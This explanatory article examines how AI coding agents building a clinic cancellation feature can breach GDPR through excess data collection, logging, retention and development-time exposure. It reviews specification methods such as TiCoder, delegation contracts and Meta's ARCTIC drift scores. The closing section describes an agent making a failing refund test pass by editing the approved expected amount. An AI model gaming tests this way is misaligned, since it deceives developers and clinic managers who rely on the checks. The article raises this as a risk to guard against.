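Article 25 requires organizations to build these principles into a system both when they decide how it will work and when they run it. Its second paragraph adds that the system must by default process only the data that each purpose needs. This limit applies to how much data the system collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores it and who can access it.

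These duties fall on the clinics, because they decide why and how to use the data. The GDPR only encourages software makers to help, in a passage quoted in the EU's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and they wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

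Health care can have further rules, such as the HIPAA Security Rule in the United States, which sets administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic health information (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*). Such safeguards help keep strangers from seeing a record, but they don't determine whether the payment company needs it.

### Collecting and returning too much

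An agent that builds a cancellation form may add fields that such forms often have, such as a phone number, a date of birth and a required reason for cancelling. The patient has already logged in, so the software needs none of these to cancel the visit. The tests fill in every field and pass, because the extra fields don't stop the form from working. But the extra questions conflict with the GDPR's limit on how much data an organization may collect.

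The software can also send out more than anyone sees on the screen. The front desk's page should show a patient's name and the time of the visit. The shortest way to build it is to send the whole appointment to the browser and let the page choose what to display:

```
def front_desk_view(appointment):
    return appointment.all_fields()
```

The receptionist sees two fields, but her browser has also received the reason for the visit, which she can read with the browser's built-in developer tools. Access control works as intended, since she is allowed to open the appointment. A test that checks the page for the name and the time will pass. The fault is in the default, which under Article 25 should make available only the data that the front desk needs.

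### Logs and outside services

Developers need enough detail in a log to find a fault, and an agent can meet that need by recording everything. For a failed refund, the appointment number would usually be enough. Most tests don't check what a log entry contains, and many never trigger the error that produces it. A log full of medical details conflicts with the rule against using more data than necessary. It can also conflict with the limit on how long data may be stored if the log is kept longer than the appointment record.

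Features unrelated to medicine can also send patient data to outside services. Suppose the manager wants to know how many patients use the new button, so the agent adds an analytics service that counts page views. If the page's address ends in `/cancel/fertility`, the service may receive the type of appointment a visitor had, along with details that identify her device. The count is correct and the test passes, but patients shared this information to get treatment, and Article 5 restricts uses incompatible with that purpose.

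### Data that stays too long

A database keeps a record until something deletes it. The manager doesn't say when to delete anything, so the agent writes no code for it, and a test that runs for a few seconds can't show which records will remain after ten years. The GDPR's storage limit requires an end date or some other way to decide when the clinics no longer need the data. An agent can't guess the right period, because the law may require the clinics to keep a medical record for years, while they may need a cancellation notice for only a few weeks.

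Organizations struggle with this even without AI. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organizations delete personal data, and 764 organizations responded. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, describes one organization that couldn't work out which retention period applied to which data, so it applied the longest one to everything.

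Deleting a person's data on request is hard because copies may be kept in several places. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, for example when the organization no longer needs it. Suppose the agent writes a function that removes a patient from the database and a test that searches the database for her afterwards. The test passes because her record is gone, but her details may still be in the error log, at the payment company, with the analytics service and in last night's backup.

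Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. If the clinics delete a patient's record on 1 March and restore their system on 5 March from a backup made on 28 February, her record returns and she may receive reminders. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about how organizations delete data in backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, but in that case it expects the organization to keep track of erasure requests and comply with them on the restored system.

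An agent could also delete too much. The right to erasure has exceptions, including legal duties to keep data and certain public health reasons, so a function that deletes all of a patient's data might destroy a medical record that the clinics have to keep.

Automated checks can give false reassurance about privacy. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform built with coding agents, where several monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. Similarly, a check that a deletion job has run doesn't prove that the data is gone.

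### What studies of generated code have found

Liao, Xing and their colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*. They first studied real Android apps to find coding habits that expose more personal data than necessary. Then they wrote 30 requests for complete apps, with no guidance on privacy, and gave them to three models and the coding tool Cursor. They analysed the resulting code with their own software and checked the findings by hand.

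| Problem in the generated apps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups without limits on what they copy | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Unused permissions, or permissions requested too early | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Retrieving more data than needed | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sensitive data in logs | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending out more data than needed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
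| No expiry or clean-up of stored data | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Poorly protected keys or account data | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 46 | 57 | 59 | 57 |

Backups account for almost half of the 219 problems. Android backs up an app's data unless the developer limits or disables this, so an app gets the risky setting when the agent writes nothing about backups. Every app can have a backup problem, but Liao and Xing wrote only three requests aimed at each kind of problem, which is part of the reason the other rows are smaller. The counts therefore don't show that excessive sharing is rare in business software.

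Many human developers leave the same default in place. Among 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each, 46% allowed backups without limits, and 7% sent sensitive data to a log. These are finished products, often from large companies, so comparing them with a model's first draft wouldn't show whether people or models do better.

When the researchers added their privacy guidelines to the requests, the number of problems fell to zero for all four systems. But the guidelines covered the same habits the researchers then looked for, so the result shows that the models could follow a list, not that the apps met every requirement of the GDPR. At the clinics, a general instruction to send only the necessary fields might have kept the reason for the visit from the payment company, but it wouldn't have told the agent that receptionists aren't allowed to see it.

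*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tested newer models against SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to assess how companies protect customers' data. One of its four tasks was to write code that accepts uploaded files together with a name and an email address. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each met 50% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5 met 75%. Adding one sentence to the prompt that called the data sensitive and named SOC 2 raised the scores to between 92% and 100%. With that sentence, the models added encryption and a way to limit how long the system keeps files.

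Without it, one of Opus 4.8's functions returned every stored name and email address to anyone who asked. But none of the six upload programs wrote an email address to a log, although the researchers had given roughly even odds that at least one would. Personal data in logs may therefore be less common in the newest models' code than the clinics' example suggests.

The study comes from Vanta, which sells compliance software and published a file of instructions for agents along with the results. Vanta generated each program only once, so small differences between models mean little. It also left out SOC 2's privacy criteria, which cover matters such as notice and consent, and scored the upload task on confidentiality instead.

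The evidence on privacy is much thinner than the evidence on security. For security, Deng and colleagues audited 200 live AI-built applications. These two privacy studies tested models on 30 requests for apps and one upload task, and neither examined AI-written software in use. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) contains more than 1,900 annotated GDPR violations in source code and describes itself as the first large collection of this kind, but it measures whether tools can detect violations, not how often models write them.

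Privacy is also harder to test than security. A tester who opens a stranger's appointment has found a security flaw, even if they know little about the clinics. But to judge whether the payment company may receive a certain field, the tester has to know why the clinics collected it and what they told their patients. Companies can make this even harder to judge by stating their purposes broadly, as in "improving services", an example given in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026).

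### Exposure during development

Patients' data can leave the clinics before anyone uses the new software. A developer investigating a failed refund might paste an error log into a conversation with the agent or let it search the live database. The agent may read hundreds of appointments to find a fault in one line of code. The pull request contains only the corrected line, so reviewers can't tell what the agent read. The developer who approved the database access may not have looked closely at what they were approving.

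Many coding agents use models run by outside companies, so anything an agent reads may be sent to those companies. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) describes a compromise in which an agent does the work on the organization's own computers and consults an outside model only when it needs help. Its questions can still contain private details, so the researchers train the agent to leave out as many of those details as it can while keeping the questions useful.

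The contract partly determines what an outside company may do with the data. Providers often promise in business contracts not to store prompts and answers or train models on them, but cheaper plans may not offer the same protection, according to *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025). *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* also objects to leaving users to filter out passwords and other secrets.

In *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), eight of the developers interviewed said they kept identifying, confidential or proprietary information out of their prompts. But Menegazzi and Canedo warn that developers may include personal data by accident. Careful prompting also doesn't protect information in files the agent opens itself, which may include a password or a patient list the developer had forgotten was there.

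If the agent reads the payment company's password, the clinics can replace it the same day, but they can't replace a patient's diagnosis. It is safer to keep real records out of the agent's reach, so that nobody has to spot a sensitive file before the agent reads it. The operator of the platform Ferris and Bonilla studied did this. Her agents could use the code, test data and a private trial version of the system, but the system's design and file permissions kept them away from live data. This is only one case, and the researchers didn't assess whether the platform complied with the law.

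Such limits are harder to set when a task is open-ended. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* points out that an agent's exact data needs may be unknown at the start, and that constant requests for permission burden the user. Invented appointments with the same notice periods and payment statuses would probably be enough to investigate the refund fault, but a fault that occurs only with certain real records would be harder to investigate this way.

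Two other studies examine personal data that a model learned in training and repeats in the code it writes. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) looked for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys from the training data of the OLMo models. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026), people confirmed leaked names in 13 of 378 (3.4%) accepted test cases from DeepSeek-V3. The clinics' patients would face this risk only if their data ended up in a model's training data, which is one reason to check whether the contract allows training on prompts.

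### Which failures appear first, and which ones people notice

No study has measured how soon these failures appear, so the order below is a judgement based on when the relevant code runs and who can see the result.

| Order of appearance | Failure | When it first happens | Order of notice | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposure during development | When the agent reads real data, before launch | 7 | Someone who checks records of the agent's sessions |
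| 2 | Too many fields on a form | When the first patient fills it in | 1 | The patient |
| 3 | Whole records in the browser | When the first page loads | 2 | A user or tester who opens the developer tools |
| 4 | Sharing with outside services | At the first page view or cancellation | 3 | A technician who watches the browser's traffic |
| 5 | Personal data in logs | At the first error that records it | 5 | A developer looking for a fault |
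| 6 | Deletion that misses copies | At the first deletion request | 4 | A former patient who gets a reminder |
| 7 | No retention limit | When the clinics no longer need the first record | 6 | An auditor |

The second, third and fourth failures could all happen within minutes of launch, so their order matters little. Unlimited retention comes last because keeping a record becomes a violation only once the clinics no longer have a reason to hold it, even though the code to delete records is missing from the start.

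The two orders differ because a failure occurs when the software mishandles data, but people notice it only if the effect reaches someone who can recognize it. A patient can see an intrusive question on a form but not the clinics' error log. If the software sends her data directly from the clinics' server to the payment company, her browser doesn't show it. The staff who could look at the log have little reason to as long as refunds arrive.

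These problems are also harder for outsiders to find than an open database, because a scanner can't inspect a website's backups or detect how long the site keeps its records. Exposure during development is the hardest to find, since it can happen before launch and leave no evidence in the finished software.

A privacy failure discovered late can be hard to undo. At 20 cancellations a day and 250 working days a year, the payment company would receive the reasons for 5,000 visits in the first year. A developer could correct `send_appointment` in a few minutes, but the clinics would still have to ask the payment company to find and delete what it had already received.

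## Ways to check code against what the business meant

Each of the clinics' three rules fits in a sentence or two. Once someone who knows a rule writes it in a form a machine can check, the machine can test every later version of the code against it. Engineers call this an executable specification, and it can range from a single example to a mathematical proof.

### From examples to proofs

| Method | What goes in | Who has to approve it | What it catches | What it misses |
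|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved examples | An input and its right output, such as 30 hours' notice and 40 euros | Someone who knows the rule | Code that gets one of these cases wrong | Cases without an example |
| Everyday scenarios | A starting point, an action and a result, in plain sentences | Someone who knows the rule, and a developer for the code behind the sentences | Wrong results after several steps | Cases without a scenario |
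| Conditions checked as the program runs | A statement that must hold every time | Someone who knows the rule, and a developer for the translation | Violations in real use, including cases nobody foresaw | Wrong results that the condition allows |
| Machine-checked proofs | The complete rule in mathematical form, with its assumptions | The same two people, with help from a specialist | Any input for which the code breaks the rule | Mistakes in the rule or the assumptions |

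A scenario usually has three parts, marked "given", "when" and "then". This one would catch code that counts calendar days instead of hours:

```
Scenario: Two days ahead on the calendar, but only 40 hours
  Given a visit that costs 80 euros and starts at 9:00 on Wednesday
  When the patient cancels at 17:00 on Monday
  Then the patient gets 40 euros back
```

The clinic manager can check every line, but a computer can't run the scenario until a developer or an agent has linked each line to code. If the code for the last line reads the amount from the confirmation page instead of from the order sent to the payment company, the scenario may pass even though the patient receives 80 euros. So a developer has to check the links, for example by confirming that the scenario fails on the old software, as FrontierCode does with agents' tests.

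Scenarios also keep protecting a rule long after they are first used. Zietsman, whose scenarios caught every bug he had planted, warns that an agent tidying up code may remove a check that enforces the rule because it looks unnecessary. The scenario will then fail, regardless of why the agent removed the check.

Conditions work differently, because they apply to real cancellations as well as to tests. In Python, `assert` stops the program if a statement is false:

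```
assert 0 <= refund <= paid
assert hours >= 48 or refund <= paid / 2
```

The second line would stop an 80-euro refund at 30 hours' notice before any money left the account. Somebody still has to decide what happens next, such as passing the case to the front desk. Otherwise the patient will just see an error. Models can write such conditions from a description of the code. Lahiri reports that model-written conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

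A proof covers every possible input, so it fails if a programmer writes "more than 48 hours" instead of "at least 48 hours", even though the code is wrong at only one value. But if the formal rule itself wrongly counts calendar days, code that refunds 80 euros at 40 hours' notice will pass the proof. A proof also can't reveal a false assumption about the world, such as the one that doesn't hold when patients cancel by voicemail.

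At the far end of this range, the specification is complete enough for a computer to generate the program from it. In Lahiri's example, a system called 3DGen turned published descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications, and then generated code that provably follows those specifications. The published descriptions were long technical standards, whereas the clinics began with one sentence.

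### TiCoder: letting programs disagree

A manager who has to invent her own examples may not think of a late cancellation. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, looks for useful examples by comparing several attempts at the same program. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
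2. A model writes a number of candidate programs and a number of tests.
3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether that test is right.
5. The user answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" means that the function has no right answer for this input, as with the square root of a negative number.
6. After a yes, the system discards the candidates that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
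7. It repeats the last three steps until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. The user then gets the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the clinics' refund code. To measure how evenly a test splits these candidates, the system divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one.

| Candidate | Refund at 30 hours (euros) | Refund at 10 hours (euros) |
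|---|---|---|
| A: always a full refund | 80 | 80 |
| B: always a full refund, written differently | 80 | 80 |
| C: a full refund up to 24 hours before, then nothing | 80 | 0 |
| D: the clinics' rule | 40 | 0 |

Three candidates pass a test for an 80-euro refund at 30 hours and one fails, so the test scores 1/3. Two pass a test for 80 euros at 10 hours and two fail, so that test scores 1 and the system presents it to the manager first. She says the refund is wrong, which removes A and B. The system then presents the 30-hour test, and she rejects that refund too, which removes C and leaves only D. With this method she only has to recognize a wrong refund, whereas an open question before coding would require her to recall the rule.

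However, if all four candidates always refund 80 euros, every test scores 0, and the scores give the system no basis for showing her a late cancellation. The method works only if at least one candidate avoids the misreading the others share. Asking for more candidates helps, but Lahiri notes that this becomes expensive for large programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 people. Each did three short Python tasks: one without TiCoder's questions, one in which they said whether a test was right, and one in which they typed a test's expected output. The researchers had prepared five programs for each task, four of them faulty, and participants had to identify the correct one if they were shown it.

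| | No questions | Judging a test | Typing the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (%) | 40 | 84 | 64 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time weren't. Lahiri, who took part in the research, describes the participants as professional developers, but the study lists six people from industry and nine from academia. The faulty programs came from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the researchers chose two tests per task that were sure to eliminate some of them. The result is encouraging for small functions, but it doesn't show how well a clinic manager could guide a current agent through a whole feature.

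The study also shows how a user's wrong answer can eliminate correct code. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting at 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of those who had to type it entered 3, so the system discarded the only correct program. Everyone who was shown the right answer accepted it, though Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that people would always reject a wrong one. They consider it essential to let users skip questions they aren't sure about.

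GPT-4's top-ranked program was right for 67% of one set of problems without questions, 82% after a simulated user answered one question, and 84% after five. The simulated user never made a mistake, and the researchers treat the results with questions as an upper limit. If real users benefit similarly, one well-chosen question may provide most of the gain.

### When a specification accepts too much

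A specification can be true and still too weak to be useful. Lahiri measures its quality by two properties:

- It is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour.
- It is complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour.

His example is a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for it that expert reviewers had rated "strong". The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to occur twice. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right result is 2, 3.

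| Result | Correct? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 5 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

An empty list has no elements that could break either condition. A program that always returns nothing would therefore satisfy the specification, and a machine could prove it. The mistake was in the direction of one arrow:

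- original: x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists
- corrected: x is in the result ⇔ x is in both lists

The original says that everything in the result is a common element. The corrected version adds that every common element is in the result.

The clinics' condition that refunds can't exceed half the price with less than 48 hours' notice has the same weakness. It is sound because it never blocks a correct refund, but incomplete because it allows an incorrect refund of 40 euros at 10 hours' notice. A condition that every patient gets something back would be unsound, because it would block refunds of zero even when zero is correct.

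Lahiri's method estimates both properties before any code exists. It starts from examples with correct outputs, which a sound specification must accept. It then changes the outputs and counts how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects. For example, the correct refund of 40 euros at 30 hours could be changed to 0, 20, 60 and 80 euros. The clinics' condition rejects 60 and 80 but accepts 0 and 20, so it scores 50% for completeness. In Lahiri's evaluation, this kind of check found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors. But it needs correct examples, so the manager still has to approve some.

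### Twelve tests for three roles

Access rules are easier to approve as a table than as a list of examples, because an empty cell shows where a decision is missing. Below, a patient's "own visit" is one they booked, and a staff member's is any visit at their clinic.

| Action | Patient | Receptionist | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an own visit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Cancel an own visit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
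| Read the reason for an own visit | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Cancel any other visit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Three roles and four actions give twelve tests. The software must do what the user asks in seven and refuse in five. A test of a refusal should also check that the visit is still on the calendar and that no money has left the account, because the software could show an error message after already cancelling the visit.

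The table also shows a problem with the clinics' own rule. If only clinicians may see the reason for a visit, patients can't read back what they typed. If the manager didn't mean that, she can correct one cell before anyone writes code.

An O'Reilly essay on AI-driven development advises developers to write down what the software must never do, as the "Refuse" cells in the table do. But the table leaves out visitors who haven't logged in and has no row for moving an appointment. If users can cancel on both a new page and an old one, the tests have to try both.

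The clinics can check data use in a similar way, by listing exactly what each recipient may get:

```
def test_payment_company_receives_only_what_it_needs():
    cancel(visit)
    assert set(payment_company.received) == {"payment_number", "amount"}
```

This test fails as soon as the software also sends the reason for the visit.

### Specification-driven development

Many developers now have an agent write a specification before it writes code, a practice called specification-driven development. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends it as a remedy for software that works but misses the original intent. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec guide the work through a series of text files, typically a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. Böckeler (2025) compared three such tools in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* and found that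 specification-driven development had no settled definition yet.

These files are mostly ordinary prose. Lahiri points out that a computer can't check code against them directly, so somebody has to turn them into tests or conditions. Such a tool could turn the clinics' request into several tidy pages stating that every patient gets a full refund. The pages would help if the manager read them and objected to that rule.

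Many people don't read specifications closely. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, analysed online discussions, and examined 266 active public projects. Most of the tool users they interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the public projects, 98% of the specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 69% of the comments on specific lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but the records contain little sign of it.

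Most of the practitioners said specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate the effect of specifications from improvements in the models. One team compared the method with ordinary prompting and found that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. They wrote that they "couldn't prove it improved the code".

Other evaluations mostly come from people who built or promoted a method:

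- Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, added checks to each stage of Spec Kit. Across 32 features, an AI judge's quality rating rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale.
- *WiseSpec* (2026) describes an agent that works from requirements. It beat three other agents in all six test settings, but the measure was whether code passed the benchmarks' tests, not whether it suited the people who had asked for it.
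- *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports on 14 engineers who used Spec Kit for four months, in a pilot that wasn't meant as a controlled experiment.

*Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a practitioners' guide, cites error reductions of up to 50% when people refined the specifications. The practitioners studied by Agarwal and colleagues report no benefit as clear as this.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small experiment on whether a specification helps human reviewers. Five reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services without running them. For one service they had an approved specification with 20 named rules, and for the other they had only a description of its functions.

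| | With specification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found (%) | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| Findings tied to a named rule (%) | 81 | 0 |
| Average time (minutes) | 48 | 27 |

The 0% follows from the setup, because reviewers without a specification had no named rules to cite. But reviewers with all 20 rules still missed almost half the faults. Banking rules such as "a transfer must not create money" are familiar enough that a specification may add little, whereas nobody can guess the clinics' 48-hour limit. The missed faults are still a reason to have a computer run the rules instead of relying on people to compare them with the code. Tests alone aren't enough either, since the author's test suite missed some faults that the reviewers found.

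Some of the benefit may come from thinking before coding, according to the same article. On simple tasks, two strong models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code straight away, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases without writing one. On the harder banking service, a weaker model's pass rate rose from 24% to 45% when it wrote a specification and then implemented it in a separate step. That gain could be due to chance or to the extra step. A strong model gained about two percentage points.

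Agarwal and colleagues similarly suspect that a specification may help people mainly because writing it makes them work out what they want. They propose comparing developers who write a specification and give it to the agent, developers who write one but withhold it, and developers who write none. If the withheld specification helps as much as the shared one, a conversation with the clinic manager might work as well as a set of files.

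### Contracts for delegated work

A delegation contract covers the whole assignment, not just the software's behaviour. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, defines it by four parts: the task, the agent's authority, what it must hand back, and how somebody will decide whether to accept the work. One for the clinics might read:

```
Task:        Add online cancellation. Leave the reminders alone.
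Authority:   You may edit the booking code. You may not open patient records.
Hand back:   Changed files, tests run, and every business rule you assumed.
Acceptance:  The clinic manager approves the refund examples.
```

Schmalbach ran agents 64 times on ten small tasks, with either an ordinary request or a contract. Every run produced correct code and stayed within its limits, so the contracts couldn't improve the results, but they did improve the reports. AI reviewers rated the evidence at 4.73 out of 5 with a contract and 3.90 without, and the share of reports that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. Runs with a contract used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

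The reviewers came from the same model family as the agents, and no person judged whether the reports were more useful. But the agents tended to supply what their contract required. All four agents whose contract required a list of remaining risks wrote one, and no agent did so unprompted. If the clinics' agent had to list the rules it assumed, it might write "a full refund at any time", which the manager could correct in a minute. Schmalbach didn't test this, and an agent may not notice every assumption it makes.

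### Inferring intent and flagging drift

When nobody has written a specification, a tool can try to reconstruct one. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a tool at Meta that does this. A model infers the purpose of a change from the developer's conversation with the agent, the related tasks and other documents, without seeing the code. A separate step summarizes the changed code in plain language without using the conversation. The system then compares the two and scores the difference, called drift, from 0 to 100. The score rises when the code leaves out part of the intended change or makes risky changes that nobody asked for.

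When sorting 118 changes into five drift categories, the system agreed with a human rater 64% of the time, and most of its errors were off by one category. It recognized very close matches and severe drift well but was weak in between. Developers who saw the score reduced drift between versions by 5.8 points more than those who didn't. However, they had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

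Meta also let some developers release changes without a colleague reviewing them first if ARCTIC's signals looked good. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of the changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. A reversal doesn't always mean a defect, and the company considers the rate acceptable for an early system. Still, the higher rate is a reason not to treat the absence of known defects as proof that the process is safe. Meta did the evaluation itself, and the data are private.

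ARCTIC could catch an agent that rewrites the reminders while adding a cancellation button. But ARCTIC would probably give the clinics' refund code a near-perfect score, because the code issues refunds, as requested in the conversation. Its plain-language summary might be more useful than its score, because a manager who can't read code could still object to the sentence "Patients receive 80 euros whenever they cancel".

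### Objections to writing it down

Specifications can be wrong too, and Zietsman concedes that no automated check can catch this. Stating the same rule in two forms helps, as long as they don't come from the same misunderstanding. If the written rule is "two days before" and the manager separately approves 40 euros for a Monday evening cancellation of a Wednesday morning visit, the two conflict and somebody has to ask which is right. If the manager has the rule wrong, every check will pass until a patient or a colleague complains.

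A specification can also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish this problem from an agent's failure to follow the specification. If the specification sets a limit of 48 hours and the agent writes 36, the code is wrong. If the clinics later change the limit to 72 hours and a developer updates only the code, the specification is wrong. A failing check looks the same in both cases, so a person has to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

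Writing everything down can take as much work as writing the code, or more now that agents do the coding. Most practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues therefore skip specifications for small tasks. The cost of a mistake is a better guide than the size of the task, since the clinics' feature took only three lines but involved money and medical data. An hour of the manager's and a developer's time might cost 120 euros in total, which is also what the clinics would lose on three cancellations at 30 hours' notice if each were refunded 40 euros too much. A page that only shows opening hours needs little more than a look.

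AI can also reduce the work of writing scenarios. Zietsman cites a case at BMW in which a tool drafted them from task descriptions in under five minutes, and practitioners often reported saving a full working day per feature. People still had to check that the drafts were right, and existing records can help them do so. The O'Reilly essay describes how an AI tool derived requirements from years of user discussions about Gson, a widely used Java library, and found a bug that thousands of tests had missed. The clinics' old emails about disputed refunds may contain the 48-hour rule.

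People often learn what they want only by using the software, so some of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues build a prototype first and write the specification afterwards. An agent can make a working cancellation page in minutes, and the manager can try it with invented patients. When she cancels a visit for the next morning and sees 80 euros refunded, she may remember the rule about late cancellations. She may also realize that she wants to waive it for patients in hospital, an exception no specification would have mentioned. The prototype should not use real data, because shortcuts meant for a demonstration tend to end up in live software, as the audit of 200 applications showed.

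After that, the clinics can release the feature in stages. For the first weeks, one clinic could have a receptionist confirm each refund the program proposes. If one in five patients cancels late, the chance of seeing no late cancellations among 20 is about 1% (0.8 to the power of 20), so the receptionist would very likely see the error before it spread to other clinics. This works for refunds because the receptionist can see the amount. Ordinary use doesn't reveal missing access control, so the twelve permission tests have to pass before the first real patient uses the page.

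### Who should approve what

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. At the clinics, different people know different parts of what those criteria should cover.

| What needs approval | Who can draft it | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund examples and scenarios | Agent or developer | Clinic manager |
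| Permission table | Developer | Clinic manager, and a clinician for medical details |
| Data that each recipient gets | Developer | Whoever is responsible for data protection |
| Code that links scenarios to the software | Agent | Developer |
| Conditions and formal rules | Agent or developer | Developer for the translation, clinic manager for examples of what they accept and reject |
| Release to the other clinics | Developer | Clinic manager |

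Whoever approves an answer also needs to know when it changes. An agent whose code fails the 30-hour test can make it pass by correcting the refund or by changing the expected amount from 40 euros to 80. In a long pull request, a developer could easily overlook the second change because it is a single number. Tools should show changes to approved examples separately, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, and the clinics should send each change back to the manager.
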